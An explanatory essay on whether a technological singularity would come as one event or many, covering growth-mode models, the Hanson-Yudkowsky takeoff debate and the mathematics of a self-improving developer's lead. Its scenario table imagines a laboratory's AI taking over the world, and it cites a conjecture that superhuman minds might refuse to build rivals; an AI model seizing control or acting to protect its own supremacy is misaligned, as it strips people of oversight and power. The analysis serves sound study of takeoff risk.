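# One singularity or many: how distributed technological change interacts with centralised power

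## What it means to ask whether there is one singularity or many

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that human affairs cannot continue as before. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. Transhumanists, who favour extending human abilities and lifespan through technology, also expect human enhancement technologies such as genetic selection, brain–computer interfaces and life extension to contribute.

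Writers nearly always speak of *the* singularity, as if there could be only one. Whether they are right matters a good deal for politics. If one laboratory or government goes through such a change first and alone, everyone else may have to live with its decisions. If the change comes in many places, by different means and over decades, states and large companies might lose power to smaller groups, or they might equally adopt the new tools themselves and become stronger.

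### The first statements

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often quote them as von Neumann's own. Ulam is describing progress as a whole here, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines or single out anyone as leading it.

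The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up the next. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's account gives a reason to speak of one singularity, because all later machines would descend from ultraintelligent ones and a great deal would depend on the first.

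Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the event its capital letter and a date, somewhere between 2005 and 2030. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman
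- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge suspected that amplifying human minds would be much easier than building artificial ones, since people already have the abilities that are hardest to build. But all four routes led to superhuman intelligence, and he took their number as a further reason to expect it. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, arguing that rapid progress without superhuman minds would bring a glut of riches but not a singularity.

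The inventor Ray Kurzweil loosened the idea again. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a "future period" and expects humans to merge with their technology during it. Kurzweil says growth will stay finite but look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. Someone who was enhanced along the way might never notice a break.

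### Nine meanings of one word

By 2010 the term had collected so many senses that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorted them into nine:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it (Kurzweil)
- self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of still better tools
- intelligence explosion: Good's feedback loop
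- emergence of superintelligence: the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, whatever follows
- prediction horizon: a point beyond which present-day people cannot foresee events (Vinge)
- phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, for instance from humans to their successors
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes
- inflexion point: the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down
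- infinite progress: some quantity reaches infinity in finite time, which few if any people believe

Only some of these meanings are compatible. Someone who uses the term for the inflexion point expects a slowdown where Good expects runaway growth. Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. In one model Sandberg reviews, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. People notice little difference between systems far below human level, so they see little change for years and then an apparent leap as machines cross the narrow human range.

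The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already complained that different meanings of "singularity" were being confused, and he separated three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Sandberg's prediction horizon) and the intelligence explosion. The three support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 is predicting something that is unpredictable on the strong event-horizon view, and is also assuming that smarter-than-human machines will not speed up the trend.

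People still use "singularity" to mean different things. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, observes that people now often use the word for the intelligence explosion itself, which is only one version of the idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, and he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That makes sense as a statement about accelerating change, but a listener who has Good's meaning in mind will hear a much stronger claim.

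Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply across the nine meanings. A singularity may be local, when the capabilities of one entity or small group take off, or global, when the whole economy develops together. These are usually called local and global takeoff, and Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued at length over which to expect. A singularity may also be fast or slow, running on the timescale of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. The definitions don't require fast to go with local or slow with global, though people tend to pair them that way. Every large firm in the world might adopt the same breakthrough within a year, or one project might pull away from the rest over several decades.

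### How the plural question arose

The futurist Jamais Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, called for an "open singularity" after a debate with the computer engineer Bill Joy, who wanted an international authority to control AI and nanotechnology. Cascio used the phrase again in a talk to the 2007 Singularity Summit, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. The talk started from four scenarios for everyday technology: immersive virtual worlds, detailed digital models of the real world, information laid over what people see, and devices that record a whole life. Cascio suggested that each could develop into a pathway to a singularity.

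In his talk, Cascio worried about who makes the choices. Programmers build their own biases into software, often without noticing, and the first intelligent machines would inherit them. Cascio therefore wanted millions of collaborators to examine the code and help write it. He granted that openness would bring accidents and some deliberate harm, but answered that secrecy brings them too and leaves fewer people who know enough to respond. Much of that answer is disputable, because it assumes that defenders gain at least as much from shared knowledge as attackers do. Cascio was still talking about one singularity, built by a great many people.

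Hanson's argument that the beginnings of farming and industry were earlier singularities prompted a blog post in June 2008, *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008). The next year, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed that two were still to come. According to a live account by The New Atlantis (2009), he told the Singularity Summit that the first superhuman AIs might learn to harness quantum computers, which use quantum mechanics to do some calculations far faster than conventional computers can. The AIs would then set off a second singularity, perhaps a few hours after the first, that they themselves could not understand.

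This has an old difficulty, which Nielsen himself had conceded. In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Nielsen (1998) pointed out that conventional computers of any size may be unable to simulate even a modest quantum computer. Hanson asked whether that was the sense of "incomprehensible" that mattered for a singularity, and Nielsen did not think it was. Conventional machines might be unable to simulate quantum ones but still predict their effects well enough, in which case the second break would exist only for engineers.

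In *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, the writer Rick Searle (2012) repeated Nielsen's suggestion of two singularities in quick succession, then asked whether singularities "arising from quite different technologies" might happen at around the same time, an idea he said he had met nowhere else. He started from the economist James Miller's argument that there are so many paths to greater-than-human intelligence that they are unlikely all to fail. Vinge had reasoned similarly. Both treated the number of paths as a reason to be confident of one singularity, but Searle saw that several paths might just as well lead to several. Countries with different laws and cultures might take different paths, and so might classes within a country, with poorer people choosing cheap genetic selection and richer people buying implants.

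Searle called all this a flight of fancy, was deeply sceptical of singularities in general, and thought the plural version perhaps less likely than the single one. He also described two ways in which a plural beginning could end in one winner. A path with an early advantage may build on its success until no other can compete with it in that society. And the first superhuman minds, of whatever kind, may decline to build rivals that would make them obsolete. These are conjectures without evidence, but they show that we can infer very little about who is left at the end from the number of technologies at the start.

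### Four questions in one

Nielsen counted breaks in time, Searle counted technologies, and Cascio cared about how many people were doing the building. None of them was mainly asking how many powers would remain afterwards, the question that most worries people who think about world politics.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or a moral code that everyone follows because the followers reward one another. The opposite is a multipolar world, such as the present one, in which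 several actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that the people living under it hardly noticed it. So a society can be plural in daily life and still have one power at the top.

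"One or many" therefore runs together four questions:

1. Does the change come as one break in time, or as a series of breaks?
2. Does one technology bring it about, or do several?
3. Does one developer get there, or do many?
4. Does one power control the world afterwards, or do many?

The answers can be mixed in almost any way.

| Imagined case | Breaks | Technologies | Developers | Powers afterwards |
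|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in several countries build similar superhuman AIs within months of one another | One | One | Many | Many |
| A world government rules over AI, genetic selection and brain implants, which many firms develop | One | Several | Many | One |
| One laboratory's AI takes over the world and then builds quantum successors that stay loyal to it | Two | Two | One | One |
| One state builds superhuman AI, and rivals steal the design before it can use its lead | One | One | One | Many |
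| Rival states all build superhuman AI and then bind themselves by a treaty that none can break | One | One | Many | One |
| Genetic selection transforms one region and AI transforms another a generation later | Two | Several | Many | Many |

In the most familiar story, the answer is "one" in every sense. Good's first machine rapidly improves itself, and then the machine or its owner rules the world. Each step in that story needs its own argument. A sudden break favours a single developer only if others cannot quickly copy the work. A single developer becomes a singleton only if it can turn a technical lead into power over armies and territory, and then keep that power. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not become a singleton, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb within four years. One case proves little about AI, but it shows that developing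 a powerful technology first does not guarantee ruling alone.

Even "one technology" needs care, because AI can improve through more than one feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. If the software loop is enough by itself, a single company might produce an intelligence explosion with the computers it already has. If all three loops are necessary, the explosion has to wait for new chip factories, and would then involve many suppliers and the governments that regulate them.

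### Production, access and control

Much of the present argument concerns one kind of AI, the model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by having computers adjust its weights repeatedly until it does well at predicting text or completing tasks. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and it accounts for much of the cost of a leading model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. If the developer lets the public download the file, the model is called open-weight.

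A technology can be scarce at one stage and plentiful at the next, and "centralised" may describe who can produce it, who has access to it, or who controls how people use it. Very few firms can produce a frontier AI model, while hundreds of millions of people may have access to one through a chatbot. If the chatbot runs on the company's own computers, the company controls its use and can refuse requests, close accounts or quickly change the model for everybody. If the company publishes the weights instead, production is just as concentrated, but the company gives up most of its control. By contrast, many factories make the same generic medicine, but control is centralised in one national regulator, which decides whether they may sell it and who may prescribe it.

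Cascio's talk for IEET asked for all three kinds of openness. People were to participate in making the singularity, everyone was to have access to it, and decisions about it were to belong to all who had a stake. One of these demands can be met without the others. Vinge reports a reviewer's fear that access would be too narrow, and that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". But Vinge also saw that wide access is not enough. He proposed software to help groups think better together, which he meant for working teams. He warned that in a political meeting the same automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

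## Whether change comes as a jump or a gradual acceleration

Growth in the world economy has sped up sharply at least twice, once when people took up farming and again when they built industry. If those were separate jumps, AI could bring a third, and "the singularity" would be one in a series. If both were parts of a single long acceleration, there may be no particular moment that marks a break.

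### Three modes of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, sets out the case for jumps. He treats economic history as a few very long periods, or modes, in each of which output doubles at a steady pace. He took the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures, and fitted curves to the resulting 54 data points, which go back two million years. Three modes were enough. These are the values in his revision of May 2000:

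| Mode | Time for output to double | When it overtook the older mode | Value of *a* for the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | (start of the data) | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, while a hyperbola, which accelerates continuously and reaches infinity on a definite date (2004, in this case), missed by 10%. The comparison slightly favours the first curve because the hyperbola has fewer numbers to adjust.

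The *a* in the table comes from the formula that Hanson used to join an old mode to a new one:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y that of the new mode, and C their combined output. The parameter *a* measures how far the new mode replaces the old. If *a* is high, the larger contribution determines nearly all of the output and the transition is sharp. If *a* is 1, the two contributions add up. If *a* is low, the modes complement each other and the transition takes longer. Farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, which fits a high value. Industry and farming complemented each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

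The formula makes total growth a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new mode. Suppose the new mode grows from a tenth of the old mode's size to ten times its size. For farming, where a is 2.4, the weight on the new growth rate rises from 0.4% to 99.6%. For industry, where a is 0.094, it rises only from 45% to 55%. This is why the table can date the arrival of industry as late as 2020. In Hanson's model, the industrial mode had only just reached the size of the old one by then, and the world economy was still growing at roughly half of industry's full rate.

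"Sharp" and "smooth" are misleading here, though, because they refer to doublings, not years. For the weight on the new mode to rise from 10% to 90%, farming had to double fewer than three times relative to hunting, while industry has to double about 67 times relative to farming. But because farming took nine centuries to double, the sharp transition to farming lasted about 2,400 years, too slow for anyone living through it to have noticed a jump. The smooth transition to industry lasts about 430 years.

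If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, output would then double every one to two and a half weeks. The final version of Hanson's paper puts the doubling time at "days, not years". Hanson also modelled how this new growth mode might arrive if it complemented the present economy as strongly as industry complemented farming. In his illustration, the change in growth is too small to notice in 2040, and in 2041 growth is 6% faster than before (3.2% a year instead of 3%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. People living through this transition would experience it as a break, even though the formula describes it as smooth.

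This is a lot to infer from two transitions, and Hanson tested how reliable the method was. Using only data up to 1900, he got industry's doubling time almost exactly right but its arrival wrong by forty years, so the model predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. The contrast between the two transitions is also doubtful, because Hanson later argued in *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the move to farming was about as smooth as the move to industry.

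### What the ancient data can show

The rival view needs only one equation. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B

The economy grows at a constant rate if B is zero, but if B is above zero it grows faster as it gets bigger, and output becomes infinite on a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without this happening. Roodman added random shocks, fitted the result to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and found a B of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. He doesn't expect that to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less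 stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) objects that the ancient data cannot support the claim that it had. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the standard population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted a growth equation to population figures up to 1700, the exponent could have been anything from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero would mean no acceleration and 0.5 would mean a lot, so the figures are compatible with either.

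The objection to steady acceleration also weakens the theory of separate modes. De Long's series uses the same kind of population estimates back to 10,000 BC, and Hanson had only two older data points to support most of the hunting mode. His curve fits the estimates with an average error of 1.7%, but the estimates themselves may be far off.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this. If historians have the population in AD 1 wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration before 1500 may vanish. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. A theory of three separate modes has more adjustable parameters, so it should have to fit the data better to be equally believable. Growth also seems to accelerate continuously after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that even the figures for 1500 to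 1800 are guesses for most of the world, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-off boost in those years.

Roodman, replying to the same post, conceded that growth may well come in episodes. When he fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it implied only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820. Growth could also combine jumps with gradual acceleration. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits population with steady exponential growth until 3000 BC, faster growth after that, and another switch around 1693, though the early figures behind any such fit are weak.

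Garfinkel's objection seems right to me about the ancient data, but it matters less for the future than one might expect.

Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps would make a third more likely than not. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also concludes that either pattern leaves room for explosive growth this century, though the case is somewhat weaker if history consists of separate modes. The two patterns differ more in how much warning they give. A new mode can begin in a small part of the economy, where it hardly affects overall growth. Christiano's example is an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

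### Bottlenecks

A technology can improve abruptly without the economy doing so, because most work has several steps and the slow ones limit the overall speed. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 hours and the rest still takes ten, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, about nine times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be only ten times faster.

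The same arithmetic allows for a late surge. If AI makes 99 of the 100 hours of work 100 times faster, the whole job becomes about 50 times faster, and if it does the same for all 100 hours, 100 times faster. So AI could take over tasks at an even pace, with modest results for years, and then produce most of the gain at the end. That late gain depends heavily on whether the last slow steps are ever eliminated, and some of them are physical or legal, such as building a power station, getting a permit or following patients through a drug trial.

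People who expect explosive growth generally assume that AI will automate nearly all the steps in research and production. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which raised output, which fed more people. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do human work would restore it, because a growing economy can buy more computers but can't simply buy more people. As Cold Takes points out, most growth models imply an explosion if machines take over both research and the production of goods. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the main counterarguments and finds explosive growth plausible, but does not consider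 high confidence justified. It leaves open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks, among others.

The steady growth of rich countries is an obvious reason for doubt. American output per person has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that economists have no simple explanation for this, and that standard growth models produce steady growth only when economists build it into the assumptions. That is a fair point about the theory, but the trend continued through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, and anyone who predicts that AI will break it needs to explain why AI is different.

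The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will bring change gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, and expect adoption to be slow however fast the inventions come. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around the new source of power, which took about forty years.

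Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several forecasters who expect a much faster transition. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything that people do, and that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the last tasks that AI still needs people to do. If those tasks include reorganising each firm, the electric motor is a good guide to the pace of change. If AI can set up and run new firms by itself, it won't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, though it will still need land, power and permits. The pace also depends on how fast AI research can speed itself up, which depends partly on the returns parameter (φ).

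### Signs in the economy of 2026

So far the American economy shows a boom in AI spending but not much change in what people produce per hour. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had by itself raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom that accompanied it raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Both figures count only the effects of higher spending and leave out any gains in productivity, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

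Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic argument that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, firms first spend time and money learning to use a technology, which holds productivity down, and collect the benefits later. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disagrees, arguing in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that measured growth of about 2.5% no longer looks like a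 technology boom after correcting for either working hours or how intensively firms were using their existing capacity.

On balance, the evidence for 2026 favours the sceptics, but it tells us little about the 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small effects at this stage, and so would someone who believes in a new growth mode, since in Hanson's illustration almost nothing is visible a year before the change. The fastest-growing parts of the economy are a better place to look for a new mode. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But many industries have grown quickly while they were small, and Hanson notes that nearly all of them slow down when the size of the whole economy starts to limit them.

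### A social break before the technical one

These arguments all assume that technology changes first and society follows. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that the order could be reversed. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. It happens when people act as if the technological singularity were near or inevitable, and their actions are powerful enough to redirect the development of AI. Ordinary protest or a delay in regulation would not count.

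The mechanism resembles a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But belief in a singularity could also prevent one, if enough people fear it and organise to stop it. Jedlička imagines two blocs forming, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and another of people who have lost work or independence to it. Their conflict might halt AI development, or the first bloc might win and speed it up. In either case, the largest upheaval could happen before the disputed machines are built, or even if they never are.

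Jedlička supports this mostly with mixed historical analogies. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. He also mentions hunger strikes against AI companies and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which aimed partly to limit the use of AI, but he concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI's spread. He does not specify how large a response must be to count as a singularity, which would make the idea hard to test.

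However, expectations about AI already affect the economy. About half of the effect on GDP that Furman estimates comes from the rise in share prices, which depend heavily on what investors think AI will earn. He warns that much of the growth could disappear if the stock market gains do. This is far from a break in society, but it shows that beliefs about AI can have large effects before the technology has done much for productivity.

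Such a break could also come at different times in different countries. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb job losses more easily than the United States because its protections for workers are stronger, and expects the Chinese Communist Party to keep a tighter hold on both the technology and public debate about it. The same AI models could therefore set off a political crisis in one country years before another, or in only one of them.

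## When self-improving AI turns a small lead into a large one

Once AI can do AI research, the takeoff might be global, with every developer speeding up together, or local. In a local takeoff, a firm only a few months ahead could end up with technology nobody else can match.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks in late 2008 about whether self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a large one. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond everyone else.

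Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

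Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was missing its most important link, because better software did not improve the brains of the people writing it. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing that makes the improvements. He pictured a small team having a deep insight, working on it privately and producing such an AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large when a few design choices are crucial, and small when information leaks, standards are shared and competitors depend on one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the factor he focused on most, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

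Hanson argued from history in a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, he said, but farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by neighbours copying them, and industry spread more evenly still. He thought a local takeoff was possible but unlikely, and was glad that somebody was working on it. As he understood Yudkowsky, an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of growth up to a critical point and two to six orders of magnitude soon after it, and that a takeoff lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument.

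Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, went back to the disagreement with a puzzle. If knowledge helps people to produce more knowledge, why isn't the most advanced country pulling further and further ahead? His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, since useful human mutations never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. The question is whether improvements to AI will spread like technology or stay put like genes. Yudkowsky described the two extremes:

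| | One project pulls away | Everyone grows together |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to exchange parts | Similar enough to trade code and improvements |
| Discoveries | Developers keep them secret | Developers publish or sell them |
| Main source of an AI's improvement | Its own work on itself | The work of all other AIs and researchers |
| A lead of seven days | Becomes a gulf | Stays small |

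The conditions need not go together, and Yudkowsky thought that very high returns could override the rest. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would find it in that time, however open the field was. He leaned towards a local takeoff mainly because he expected such returns.

Events have favoured Hanson's view of designs. Frontier models now resemble one another closely, and a method that works in one usually works in another. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Hanson also thought well of Cyc, a project to write down human knowledge by hand. Today's models learn theirs from data. Yudkowsky used the protein problem as an example of a stage at which a lead might grow. DeepMind largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, far ahead of its competitors, but by the time it published the details in 2021, an academic group had built a similar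 program. DeepMind's program could not improve itself, though, so this case doesn't test the part of the argument that mattered most to Yudkowsky.

Recent evidence also gives some support to Hanson's belief that progress comes from many small insights. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed in public to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps with an average gain of only 4.4% each.

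### What half a year is worth

Yudkowsky's own mathematics in 2008 was simple. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares a constant investment, which earns the same amount every year, with one whose owner reinvests the returns and so gets compound growth. Roodman's equation for the world economy, applied to a single developer, covers the cases that Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about:

A′ = g × A^φ

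Here A is the capability of a developer's AI and A′ is the rate at which it rises. The constant g sets the overall speed, and the returns parameter φ equals Roodman's B plus 1. If φ is 1, every doubling of A takes the same amount of time. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if φ is above 1, each takes less time.

The table compares two developers on the same curve, with g equal to 1 per year, by dividing the leader's capability by the follower's. The follower starts with A = 1, and the leader starts where the follower will be in six months. Neither copies the other.

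| φ | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.09 after ten years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 for ever |
| 7/6 (about 1.17) | 1.69 | 2.2 after two years, 64 after five |
| 2 | 2 | 6 after 0.4 years, no limit at 0.5 years |

In the last row, where φ is 2, the follower's first doubling takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. The leader starts one doubling ahead and has only half a year to go. Capability can't really become infinite, and the leader would first run into some limit that the equation leaves out. But wherever that limit is, the follower would have reached only A = 2 when the leader got there.

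When φ is 0.5, both developers keep improving and the follower is 36 times better after ten years. The leader's proportional advantage has nearly vanished, although the absolute gap has grown from 0.56 to 3.06. The follower remains exactly six months behind in every row, but self-improvement in this model can change how large an advantage those six months give the leader.

A self-improving AI could progress gradually, at least at first, under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggested in *Hard Takeoff*. He argued that it would either peter out or explode, because anything in between needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he called this narrow gap the "soft takeoff keyhole". φ is unlikely to be exactly 1, but with φ at 7/6, growth is explosive only in the long run. The leader's advantage barely changes for the first two years, so rivals have time to respond. One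 reader of the post made a related objection, that the constant can take any value, so even compound growth may be slow.

### How long one round takes

In a January 2026 blog post on whether one AI or many will hold power, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that self-improvement puts the leader out of reach only if its capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. If the doubling time is steady, the leader is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes it about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

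The length of each round of self-improvement matters as much as the return on it, as a nuclear reactor illustrates. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Yudkowsky explains that the reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. With the same multiplication from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. He used the comparison to distinguish an AI that can reinvest its gains at once from one that has to wait for new chip factories.

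Millidge points out that even software improvements take time with today's AI, because training a new model commonly takes three to six months. A six-month lead is therefore enough for one or two rounds of training. A large language model also produces at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second, whereas Yudkowsky had assumed that a machine mind would run at roughly the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of steps a second. Improvement could become faster, since developers can quickly change the software around a model without retraining it, and future systems may learn continuously, as people do. But Millidge notes that people who try to improve their own thinking skills rarely get very far.

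A short doubling time makes a lead valuable even if φ is 1 or a little below, and a high φ helps a leader less if the first rounds are slow and rivals are close behind. Much of the debate about runaway growth concentrates on φ and neglects how fast the first rounds are.

### Whether the returns diminish

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume the growth they need to prove. One of Thorstad's main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

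The 18-fold rise in research doesn't prove that φ is low. It amounts to about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. Each doubling of research thus yielded roughly five doublings of the product. If the chips had been doing the research, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research, progress would have accelerated sharply.

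Thorstad's objection about inputs and intelligence is harder to answer, because doubling the number of transistors did not double the amount of research. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains in performance. Yudkowsky described the same pattern in 2013 as the case for an "intelligence fizzle". He replied that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each step from ape-like ancestors to modern humans. His evidence comes from only one lineage, and time spent under natural selection is a poor guide to how much computing power a training run needs. But a linear gain on a chess scale may matter a great deal in practice, so Thorstad's examples don't settle the question either.

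Forethought researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to measure the returns to AI software research directly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what happens if AI takes over all the research but the stock of chips stays the same. Their measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If r is above 1, each software improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next one, and progress accelerates.

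A little algebra connects r to φ. Suppose that AI does all the research, in proportion to its capability A. Let E be the total effort so far, so that A = E^r and E′ = A. Then

A′ = r × E^(r−1) × A = r × A^(2 − 1/r)

and φ is 2 − 1/r. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden took r to lie somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That puts φ anywhere from −0.5 to about 1.7. The middle value gives 7/6, the row of the table in which nothing dramatic happens to the lead for the first two years.

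The speed of the whole process also matters. Davidson and Houlden allow for AI researchers making software progress several times faster from the outset. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A rival six months behind would be missing a year and a half of progress at the old pace if three years were compressed into one, and five years of progress if ten were.

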